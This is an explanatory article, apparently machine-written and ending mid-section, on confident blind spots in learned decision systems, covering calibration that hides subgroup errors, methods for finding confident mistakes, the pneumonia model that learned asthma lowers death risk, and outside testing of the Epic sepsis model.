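# Blind spots in AI systems that help decide diagnosis, sentencing and targeting

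## What a blind spot is and why a system's confidence does not reveal it

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a person wrote, such as software that learns from earlier patients' records to estimate a patient's risk of death. Such systems now help doctors reach diagnoses, judges set sentences and armed forces choose targets. Many of their mistakes come with a warning, such as a low probability attached to the answer. A blind spot is a kind of case that a system gets wrong without any sign of the error in its output or confidence. For example, a skin-lesion classifier has a blind spot if it labels melanomas on dark skin harmless with the same 95% confidence it gives for ordinary moles.

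Confidence is the probability that a system assigns to its own answer being right, as in "pneumonia, 90%". A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) give the example of a well-calibrated weather forecaster, for whom it rains on 60% of the days with a forecast of 60%. Formally, a predictor *p* is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *v* that it outputs, the average outcome among the cases with *p*(*x*) = *v* is *v* (counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0).

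Ten more terms recur in the study of these errors.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | A difference between the cases in a system's training data and those it meets in use | A model learns from one maker's scanner and then reads images from another's |
| Proxy label | A recorded outcome that stands in for the one that matters | An arrest, where the question is whether the person committed a crime |
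| Selective labels | Outcomes on record for only some cases, because an earlier decision hid the rest | Nobody learns whether a defendant whom the judge kept in jail would have fled |
| False negative | A case that has the condition in question and that the system declares free of it | A scan with a tumour that the software passes as clear |
| AUC | The chance that a system scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | At an AUC of 0.8, the sick patient outranks the healthy one in four pairs out of five |
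| External validation | Testing a system on data from a place or time that its developer did not use | A hospital runs a vendor's alarm on its own past admissions |
| Audit | An examination of a system's behaviour by someone other than its developer or operator | Reporters compare a court's risk scores with what defendants later did |
| Abstention | A system's withholding of its answer on a case; also called selective prediction | Software returns "no result" for a blurred scan |
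| Deferral | Abstention in which the case goes to a person, who decides it | The blurred scan goes to a radiologist |
| Automation bias | The tendency of people to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong | A doctor drops a correct diagnosis because the software suggests another |

### Known and unknown unknowns

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) sorts a model's errors by how confident the model was. A known unknown is a case the model gets wrong with low confidence, and an unknown unknown is one it gets wrong with high confidence.

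Their example is a program that tells cats from dogs. In its training pictures, all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. The program has access to the shape of the nose, the whiskers and the eyes, but colour alone separates the two animals perfectly in those pictures, so it may come to rely only on colour. If it does, it will label a white dog "cat" with high confidence, even when the picture is clear, because the dog's colour matches that of cats in the training pictures.

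The distinction matters because the usual safeguard is to send doubtful cases to a person. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes the practice for photographs, where a person checks an image only if the model is unsure whether it shows a cat. This catches known unknowns but misses every white dog that the model confidently labels a cat. Any deferral rule that relies on the system's own confidence has the same gap. The boundary between known and unknown unknowns is partly a choice. Lakkaraju and colleagues counted anything above 65% as confident in their experiments, and a higher threshold would turn some unknown unknowns into known unknowns.

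### Perfect calibration with a blind spot inside it

Even if a system is calibrated, so that it is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence, a user does not necessarily know what to expect. An invented example shows why.

A model assigns 90% confidence to its answer in each of 1,000 cases. It gets 890 of the 950 ordinary cases right. The other 50 cases belong to a group that no column in the data records, such as patients with an unusual medical history, and the model gets 10 of those right.

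| | Cases | Right | Share right | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 950 | 890 | 93.7% | 90% |
| Unrecorded group | 50 | 10 | 20% | 90% |
| All cases | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% |

The model is 90% confident in its answers and exactly 900 of 1,000 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. Yet it gets 80% of the group wrong. The overall figure hides this because the model is underconfident on ordinary cases and overconfident on the group, and the two errors cancel. At 90% confidence, 855 of the 950 ordinary cases should be right, but 890 are, which is 35 more than expected. In the group, 45 of the 50 cases should be right, but only 10 are, which is 35 fewer than expected. The group makes up a twentieth of the cases and accounts for 40 of the 100 mistakes.

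Collecting more data of the same sort does not help, since a million cases in these proportions would give the same 90%. A stricter threshold for action does not help either, because members of the group get the same number as everyone else. Adding a column for the medical history would help, because anyone could then sort the table by it and see 10 where there should be 45.

Gopalan and Hu point out that calibration is a guarantee on average over a whole population, so a predictor can satisfy it while misjudging a small set of patients with a particular history. A predictor that gives every patient the average risk is also perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor tell who is ill. They discuss a stronger requirement, multicalibration, under which confidence must also match results within each of a large collection of subgroups. A person or procedure has to choose those subgroups,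 and *Clustered Calibration* (2025) observes that predictions for groups outside the collection can remain wrong without anyone noticing.

Other guarantees about uncertainty have the same weakness when they hold only on average. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of cases. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) tested the standard method on records from MIMIC-IV, a hospital database, and found that it reached the chosen rate overall but fell short for several clinically important groups of patients.

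In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for this kind of cancelling in language models. For each region of possible inputs, they estimate the average gap between what turns out true and the probability the model gave. (In the example above, the gap is +3.7 points for ordinary cases and −70 points for the group.) Their method learns to place inputs with similar gaps near one another and then averages over neighbours, so nobody has to name the groups beforehand. They applied it to twelve models on four sets of questions, which gave 48 pairings. In 18 of these, calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall figure by at least 0.06. The worst region in those 18 held 41% of the test cases on average, so a hidden region can be large. The method needs the true answers to a good number of cases, and they tested it on base models, which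 companies usually train further before releasing them as products.

### Why a system may be unable to notice

The 1,000 cases do not show why the model failed to lower its confidence for the 50. Sometimes a model could have done so with better training, but sometimes this is logically impossible, as the following five-step argument shows.

1. A system turns each case into an internal picture, the set of numbers on which it then works. For a simple risk score the picture may be no more than a row of twenty recorded facts.
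2. The system computes everything it puts out from that picture. This covers the answer, the confidence, any explanation, and any report on how reliable it is with cases of this sort.
3. Take two cases, A and B, that have the same picture and different truths. Two patients might have identical rows although one of them has a condition that nobody entered.
4. The same computation on the same numbers gives the same result. (If the program draws random numbers along the way, the range of possible results and their odds are the same.)
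5. The system therefore treats A and B alike. An answer that is right for A is wrong for B, and a warning that goes up for B goes up for A as well. No output can mark B as the odd one.

Let *P* turn a case into its picture and let *g* be any computation on pictures. If *P*(A) = *P*(B), then *g*(*P*(A)) = *g*(*P*(B)). In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) states this as a lemma about any agent whose behaviour depends on an input only through how the agent perceives it, and says the lemma covers self-reports.

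The conclusion is only that the system cannot tell A from B. It leaves open how confident the system will be about either. If half of all cases with that picture were of type B, and the training data reflected this, a well-trained model would assign 50% to each, and everyone would know to be careful. The problem arises when B is rare. Suppose all 1,000 cases in the example share one picture. Then 90% is the best number available, and it is correct for the 1,000 cases as a whole. The group of 50 also gets 90% because ordinary cases outnumber it 19 to 1. If the training data had left the group out, the model would have assigned something nearer 94%.

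Gianni (2026), in *Predicting silent failures of learned inference under restricted access*, built a physical version of this. Using real X-ray cross-sections of objects, Gianni simulated a scanner in which no ray passes through one small disc. Two learned systems estimated the average density inside the disc, each with an interval meant to contain the truth 95% of the time. Gianni then inserted foreign material or voids into the disc. Since no ray crosses it, the insertions don't change the measurements, the interval, or any of the nine checks that a system can run without knowing the truth. In 53% of trials with a simple insertion, one of the two systems missed it silently, meaning that it raised no alarm and the true value was outside its interval. For the densest insertions the figure was 87%. The insertions don't account for all of the 53%, because the five cross-sections in that test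 produced silent misses 20% of the time with nothing inserted. The argument predicts the rise above that level.

Before any trial in the same experiment, Gianni scored 240 planned alterations, inside the disc and elsewhere, for how likely each was to go unseen. The ranking agreed well with the results (rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.84 for the two systems). Much of that agreement came from knowing where the rays do not reach. A designer can therefore add a standing warning about the disc, but it will be the same for every object, whether or not the disc contains something.

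### Where the argument stops

The argument applies to cases that the system receives one at a time. If a user puts two case histories into a single input, the pair is a new case with its own picture, which may preserve a difference that was lost when each history was entered alone. But putting two identical rows of figures together does not make them differ. A new measurement can also distinguish A from B. If they differ on a blood test, adding the result gives them different rows, and the system with the blood test is in effect a different system from the one without it. The same is true of adding a tool, such as a search of the patient's older files.

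Outcomes can also reveal a blind spot later. Once a hospital learns which patients died, it knows which of its identical rows were of type B, and many unexpected deaths are a reason to lower the system's confidence for that row. This requires known outcomes, and with selective labels they are missing for some cases, so the evidence never accumulates there.

Many real errors are of a different kind, in which the system has the relevant information but does not use it. In the white dog case, for example, the program had the dog's nose and whiskers among its features but had learned to give them no weight. A better model, or a second program monitoring the first, could have used them.

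Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are an attempt at such a second program. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the general method, called out-of-distribution detection, which scores how unlike the training data an input is and rejects the input if the score passes a threshold. Such a detector might well reject a picture of a lorry, but it has more difficulty with the dog. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that many detectors measure only whether an input produces unusual features inside the model, and these fail when the features do not separate new cases from familiar ones. If a model has kept only colour, a white dog produces features typical of a cat. Language models have a similar problem. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that false answers based on strong associations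 look much like true ones internally. Detectors scored an AUC of only 0.48 to 0.69 on these answers, against 0.86 to 0.93 on other false answers.

A system's inability to notice the difference between two cases can be partial or complete. If some trace of the difference remains in the system's own numbers, a better method may find it, though only testing can show whether it does. No analysis of those numbers can separate two cases that are identical in them.

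### How outsiders look for confident errors

If the system's confidence does not reveal its errors, someone has to find them by comparing its answers with the correct ones. Checking random cases is simple but very slow when errors are rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) calculates the work involved for a program that screens web pages for hate speech, which appears on fewer than one page in 1,000. If the program is right 95% of the time both on pages with hate speech and on pages without it, a checker has to read about 20,000 pages to find one piece of hate speech that the program passed as harmless.

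The researchers turned the search into a paid game. Workers hired online received a nominal fee for submitting pages they thought the program would misclassify, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents that rose with the program's confidence in its mistake. In the first version, players waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, because other people had to judge each page first. The second version showed players the program's classification immediately, but they found it much easier to submit harmless pages that the program labeled as hate speech than hate speech that it labeled as harmless. The researchers therefore created a separate game for each type of error.

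In the final version, the hate-speech program misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted. The ordinary random sample, spread evenly over levels of confidence, found errors in 9% of pages. For a second program, which screened for adult content, the figures were over 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors that workers found were pages the program had called harmless with 100% confidence. These percentages measure how well the search finds errors, not how often the programs failed in daily use. The errors also seemed to form coherent areas that the programs missed, more than isolated oddities.

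Lakkaraju and colleagues took the terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" from this line of work but used an algorithm for more of the search. It takes the cases that a model has confidently put in one class and groups them by similar features and confidence. It then gets the true label, usually from a person, for one case in each group. After that it checks more cases from groups that have yielded errors, while still sampling the others occasionally. In the test with pets, the researchers trained a model on black dogs and on cats of other colours. The algorithm checked many cases from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs but few from groups of white cats, which the model had seen in training. For the same number of labels, it did better than choosing cases at random or choosing those least like the training data. It also did better than choosing the cases where the model was least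 confident, which is the approach that a focus on known unknowns encourages.

The method assumes that errors cluster and that the recorded features can describe the clusters. Lakkaraju and colleagues state both assumptions, and write that where the second fails, no learning algorithm would do better than blind search. The merged case therefore limits the outsider too. An oracle can still recognise a single error of this type, but there is no pattern in the recorded features that would help find the next one.

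Both studies are old, but their ideas are still in use. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) combined them by deriving readable rules that approximate a model's confident answers and giving each rule to paid workers as a challenge. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes CATS4ML, a public contest that revived the game for image classifiers.

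Most later work is called slice discovery, where a slice is a group of cases that share a failure. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes how the methods developed. Programs from around 2020 clustered a model's errors, and people had to guess what the errors in each cluster had in common. Later programs had a second model describe each cluster in words, but the description may fit the second model better than the first. *CB-SLICE* works on models that predict readable concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", before they reach a diagnosis, so it can trace a cluster of wrong diagnoses to the concept the model predicted wrongly. *GH-ESD* (2025) warns that a high error rate in a subgroup need not indicate a systematic failure. It keeps a hypothesis about a failing group only if errors become steadily more likely the better a case fits the hypothesis. *Active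 Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses an oracle, a person who confirms case by case whether an error belongs to the slice under study.

Methods for fixing blind spots have lagged behind methods for finding them. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) asked people and, separately, a large language model to explain in a sentence or two why a smaller model had gone wrong, then write new training examples to match. Retraining on these examples cut the number of confident errors by 19% on average, leaving about four in five. The language model's examples cut them by 22%, compared with 16% for the people's, at less than a tenth of the cost.

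### Four places where blind spots begin

How much any of these searches can find depends on where the blind spot came from. The cases in medicine, the courts and war show four sources, and some cases involve more than one.

- Missing information. The record lacks the fact that separates two kinds of case, as with the pneumonia model that learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, from data that left out the extra care behind the good results. Someone who knows the wards may spot this at once, while a search confined to the record can miss it for good.
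- Wrong labels. The outcome that the system learned to predict is a proxy for the one that matters. Here calibration can mislead badly, because the test uses the same labels as the training did. A score may match arrests to the decimal point and still be wrong about crime.
- Changed conditions. The system meets cases unlike those it learned from. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists differences in patient populations, hospital protocols and makers of equipment, and notes that models trained on particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from others. External validation is the natural check, provided that someone repeats it when the conditions change again.
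- Stale data. The learned rule may be sound, but the entry it reads about this particular case was true once and no longer is, like a map that marks a building by its former use. Confidence that comes from the rule does not fall as the entry ages, unless the entry carries a date and the system takes account of it.

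## The pneumonia model that learned that asthma lowers the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, American researchers tested whether machine-learning systems could help decide which patients with pneumonia needed to be admitted to hospital. Treating mild cases at home is cheaper and usually more comfortable for the patient. The plan was to estimate each arriving patient's probability of death, admit those at high risk and send the rest home with antibiotics.

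*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model. The data covered 14,199 adult inpatients at 78 hospitals in 23 states, of whom 10.86% died. Each record held 46 facts about the patient, such as age, earlier illnesses, blood tests and X-ray findings. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

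For each model, the researchers counted the deaths among the patients with the lowest predicted risk. For seven of the eight models, no more than two of the roughly 435 patients in the lowest-risk tenth had died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

The neural network was among the most accurate models, but its AUC was only about 0.02 above that of logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up a weighted score for each factor. Accounts of the project also cite a much wider gap, 0.86 against 0.77. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reported that gap for 2,287 other patients, and counted severe complications and some intensive-care admissions along with deaths. Part of the gap may come from a fault in one particular regression model, which scored 0.83 when trained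 on fewer cases.

The researchers nevertheless decided that the neural networks were too risky for patients and used logistic regression instead. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Caruana had worked on the original project, so this is a participant's account, written some twenty years later.

### How asthma came to look protective

One of the project's methods produced readable if-then rules, including a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients. This pattern was really in the data.

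1. A patient with asthma arrives with pneumonia. Doctors consider the combination very dangerous and usually send the patient straight to intensive care.
2. The treatment works so well that these patients die less often than pneumonia patients in general.
3. The model's training data include the asthma and the survival. They don't include the intensive care, because the 46 facts describe the patient's condition and history, not the treatment.
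4. The model associates asthma with survival and lowers its estimate of the risk.
5. A hospital that relies on the estimate sends the next patient with asthma home, without the care that produced the good results.

Statisticians call this confounding by treatment, where a factor seems to protect patients because it prompts doctors to give them a treatment that protects them. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Some of the lower risk may therefore be genuine, but the data cannot show how much.

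Nobody knows how many people the mistake would have harmed, since the researchers dropped the neural networks before any clinical trial. Caruana and colleagues write that people with asthma face a much higher risk if they aren't hospitalized, but nobody can estimate that risk from the database, because everyone in it was an inpatient. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 1997. To use the predictions to decide whom to admit, they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, which isn't true of patients with asthma.

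This makes the blind spot harder to remove than the one in the invented example of 1,000 cases, where adding a column of data was enough. A column recording whether each patient was treated at home or in hospital would have the same entry in all 14,199 rows.

### Why the test favoured the mistake

Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they go to intensive care and 25% would die at home (these figures are invented). The test patients are a random sample from the same hospitals, where doctors sent patients with asthma to intensive care, so about 5% of those with asthma die in the test data too. On that data, a model that predicts a 5% risk for them is well calibrated and one that predicts 25% appears badly wrong, even though 25% is the risk that matters when deciding whether to send them home.

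The model would also be confident. It would put the chance of survival at 95%, and 95% of such patients in the test data would survive. That estimate is correct for patients who receive the usual care, but the hospital needs to know how many would die without it.

More data of the same kind would only make the 5% estimate more precise. In the 1997 study, the neural network's error rate stopped improving noticeably after about 3,000 training cases. External validation would have helped only if the new hospital treated asthma differently. The original data already came from 78 hospitals.

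The 2005 study shows that such a test can make a model look safer than the evidence justifies, even when the data include people treated at home. Of 686 test patients, the neural network recommended home treatment for 394, and five of these (1.3%) died or had another of the serious outcomes. Doctors had sent 280 home, of whom five (1.8%) had such an outcome. At least 114 of the network's 394 had therefore been in hospital, and their good results came with hospital care. The figures don't show that the network could have spared 114 more people a hospital stay at no extra risk.

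### How readable models exposed it

The researchers found the asthma problem by reading the rule learner's rules. They never saw it in the neural network, whose roughly 600 numerical weights are hard to interpret. They inferred that if the rule learner had learned the pattern, the more accurate network must have learned it too.

The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, for example by retraining it without those patients, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that no one had noticed. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see its weight on asthma and change it.

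In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a type of model that is both readable and accurate, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. It has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

where β₀ is a baseline, each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one factor, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of factors, such as age and cancer. The model adds up the scores and converts the total into a probability. At a baseline risk of 10%, one extra point raises the risk to about 23%. Since a factor affects the prediction only through its own curve and any pairs it belongs to, a doctor can look at a graph and see exactly what the model does with, say, body temperature.

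The pneumonia model had 46 terms for single factors and ten for pairs of factors. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees and is hard to read. So on these data the readable model was no less accurate. Its graph for asthma showed the old pattern, in which asthma lowered the risk of death. A user could remove this pattern by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing the graph so that asthma raised the risk.

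Deleting asthma from the data and retraining is less reliable. Caruana and colleagues note that removing a correlated factor from the model changes the remaining curves. Part of the effect might then shift to wheezing, which is also among the 46 facts.

### What a reader can miss

The new model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that the cause was again earlier and more aggressive care, and recommended further investigation. Nobody had noticed these patterns in the 1990s. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the old neural network had probably learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk. The researchers missed this because the rule learner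 had produced no rules about either condition. A readable model can therefore leave out patterns that another model has learned from the same data.

Readers also have to know enough to recognise an error in a graph. The asthma pattern stood out because it contradicted what doctors know, but other patterns in the model were harder to judge. The predicted risk rises abruptly at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement and a change of insurance, and that the second might mean doctors treat people over 85 differently, or might be an artefact of the model. They could not tell from the graph which explanation was correct.

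Larger models are also harder to inspect. The same paper describes a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms. The researchers looked at only the six terms that contributed most to the prediction for each of three patients. This can explain a particular prediction, but it would miss a harmful term that matters only to a few other patients.

A pattern can also be medically correct and still lead to harm, in which case even an expert reader has nothing to object to.

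### Accurate predictions that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital wants to use less radiotherapy in patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and reserves the treatment for patients with the best prospects. The model correctly learns that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help.

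To see what happens to the model's measured accuracy, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and that radiotherapy has no effect on survival with slow-growing tumours but raises it from 30% to 50% with fast-growing ones.

| | Survivors, slow-growing (of 100) | Survivors, fast-growing (of 100) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours get it | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

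Van Amsterdam and colleagues show in an appendix to their 2023 preprint that, with only two groups, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who were in the group with the better forecast, and the share of the dead who were in the other group. Before the change, these shares are 70 of 120 and 50 of 80, which average 0.60. Afterwards both are 70 of 100, so the AUC rises to 0.70. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, although twenty more people have died.

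Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once it guides treatment. They prove that this must happen if treatment goes to the patients with the best forecasts and does not reduce survival in any group. The model is also harmful if it takes treatment away from a group that benefited. The proof assumes two groups of patients in constant proportions and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one, and real hospitals are more complicated. In simulations with a range of plausible treatment effects, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC.

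The asthma model's AUC, by contrast, would have fallen, because patients it rated as safe would have gone home and some would have died. Monitoring might have revealed the mistake, but only through those deaths. However, AUC can also fall when a model helps patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of a dangerous drop in blood pressure. If doctors respond in time and prevent the drop, the warning looks like a false alarm, and the hospital may abandon a model that is saving lives.

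Calibration is more sensitive to such changes, but it does not show whether outcomes improved or worsened. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but 30% survive, so a check would find the discrepancy. A model that improved survival would also produce a discrepancy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it has changed no group's outcomes, either because treatment stayed the same or because the change in treatment had no effect.

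Retraining the model on the new outcomes can make the problem worse. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital does not offer the machine and the patient dies. After several years of such decisions, the hospital retrains the model on the results, and the estimate for these patients falls to 0%. Even if the machine has improved in the meantime, the retrained model cannot account for this, because the data include no such patients who were treated with it.

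One remedy is to predict what would happen to a patient under each available treatment. This requires data from randomised trials, or records that include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. The 1997 pneumonia database had no patients treated at home, so it could not have supported such a model.

The other remedy is to test the effect of using the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly give some caregivers access to the model and then compare how the two groups' patients fare. Cooper and colleagues suggested much the same for pneumonia in 1997, after ruling out a trial that would send patients home at random because it would be unethical. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that such trials can take years, and that changes in patients or treatment may have made the model out of date by then.

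## The Epic sepsis model and what outside testing found

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic sepsis model before outside researchers had tested it properly, whereas the researchers who built the pneumonia models kept the risky ones away from patients. The sepsis model's developer, Epic Systems, sells record-keeping software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, and the model runs inside that software.

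Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection that damages the body's organs. According to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, it affects 1.7 million US adults a year, and its signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, can resemble those of other conditions. Roughly one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Antibiotics and fluids work best early. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. A warning is therefore useful only if it comes before doctors would have acted anyway.

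The original model is a logistic regression, the same kind of weighted sum that the pneumonia project used. Epic fitted it to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the model turns the data in a patient's record, including any antibiotics, into a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and a score at or above it triggers an alert. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. The score has no measure of uncertainty, so staff cannot tell whether a 4, for example, is well founded.

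### The test at Michigan

The University of Michigan's health system had licensed Epic's sepsis model, which Epic described as highly accurate, but nobody independent had checked it. Karandeep Singh, who chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at the health system, tested the model with Andrew Wong and other colleagues. They published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* summarises the study.

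An outside test of Epic's sepsis model covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's information sheet. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

Only 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, so staff would need to evaluate about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. (Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives 15, which does not fit these counts.) If staff responded to every high score and looked for sepsis in the next four hours, the same article gives 109.

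The team also recorded whether patients received timely antibiotics, meaning before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The published figures give this breakdown of the 2,552 cases:

| | Timely antibiotics | No timely antibiotics | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| No alert | about 1,025 | about 685 | 1,709 |

An early warning could have helped most in the cases in the second column, where doctors acted late or not at all. The model flagged 183 of those roughly 870 cases, or 21%, not much more than the 18% of all stays it flagged.

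### Why the developer's figures were higher

Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis. Singh pointed out that hospitals and departments bill differently. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The choice of definition can change the results considerably. When Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 stays, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC of a later version of Epic's model ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

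Local conditions probably contributed too, since the training data came from three health systems that did not include Michigan's. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a separate comparison of hospitals, in which the model performed worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

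The third reason is timing. When Epic developed the model, it dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. A test can also credit the model for scores it produced after a doctor already suspected sepsis.

### A score that repeats the doctor's suspicion

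Suppose that 10 of 100 patients have sepsis. A doctor examines everyone and orders a blood culture (a test for bacteria) for 17 of them, eight with sepsis and nine without. A program then scores each patient 1 if the doctor ordered a culture and 0 if not.

Pairing each of the 10 patients who have sepsis with each of the 90 who don't gives 900 pairs for calculating the AUC. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in 648 pairs, and the scores are equal in 234. Counting a tie as half, the AUC is (648 + 117) / 900 = 0.85, which is better than the figures on Epic's information sheet. But the doctor already suspects sepsis in all 17 patients with an alert, and the two patients with sepsis whom the doctor missed have a score of 0. An hour earlier, before any orders, every patient has a score of 0 and the AUC is 0.5.

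Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer. The data include the doctors' actions, which the model can use as a shortcut, whereas in the asthma problem the doctors' treatment was missing from the data.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the Epic model depended on such information. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or blood lactate tests as signs that a doctor suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then evaluated the model three times, using an earlier cut-off each time.

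| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that a doctor suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Alerts in the last row were correct 5% of the time, which is no better than guessing, since about 5% of all patients had sepsis. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in a statement that some of the model's data probably encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*).

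Leakage may not account for the whole drop, because a record also contains less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15, so more than half of the Epic model's loss may reflect the difficulty of predicting sepsis early. Still, one would expect the Epic model to show a larger drop if it relied on orders.

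*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also found that warnings came late. In two county emergency departments, the original version of the model caught 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement that Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. It said their threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

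It is true that a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would also have missed more than 67% of cases. The AUC would have stayed the same, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. The 183 patients were real, but finding them would have taken 6,971 alerts, or about 38 per patient.

Epic also argued that hospitals had benefited in practice, citing an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes (Epic, 2021). Another study found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a South Carolina hospital system switched on alerts than before. Dutta and colleagues consider that study prone to bias, because it identified sepsis by billing codes and staff who were more alert to sepsis may have recorded milder cases. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the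 time to antibiotics. A model that ranks patients poorly could still save lives by making staff more attentive, but it's unclear from these studies whether Epic's model did.

### The revised model

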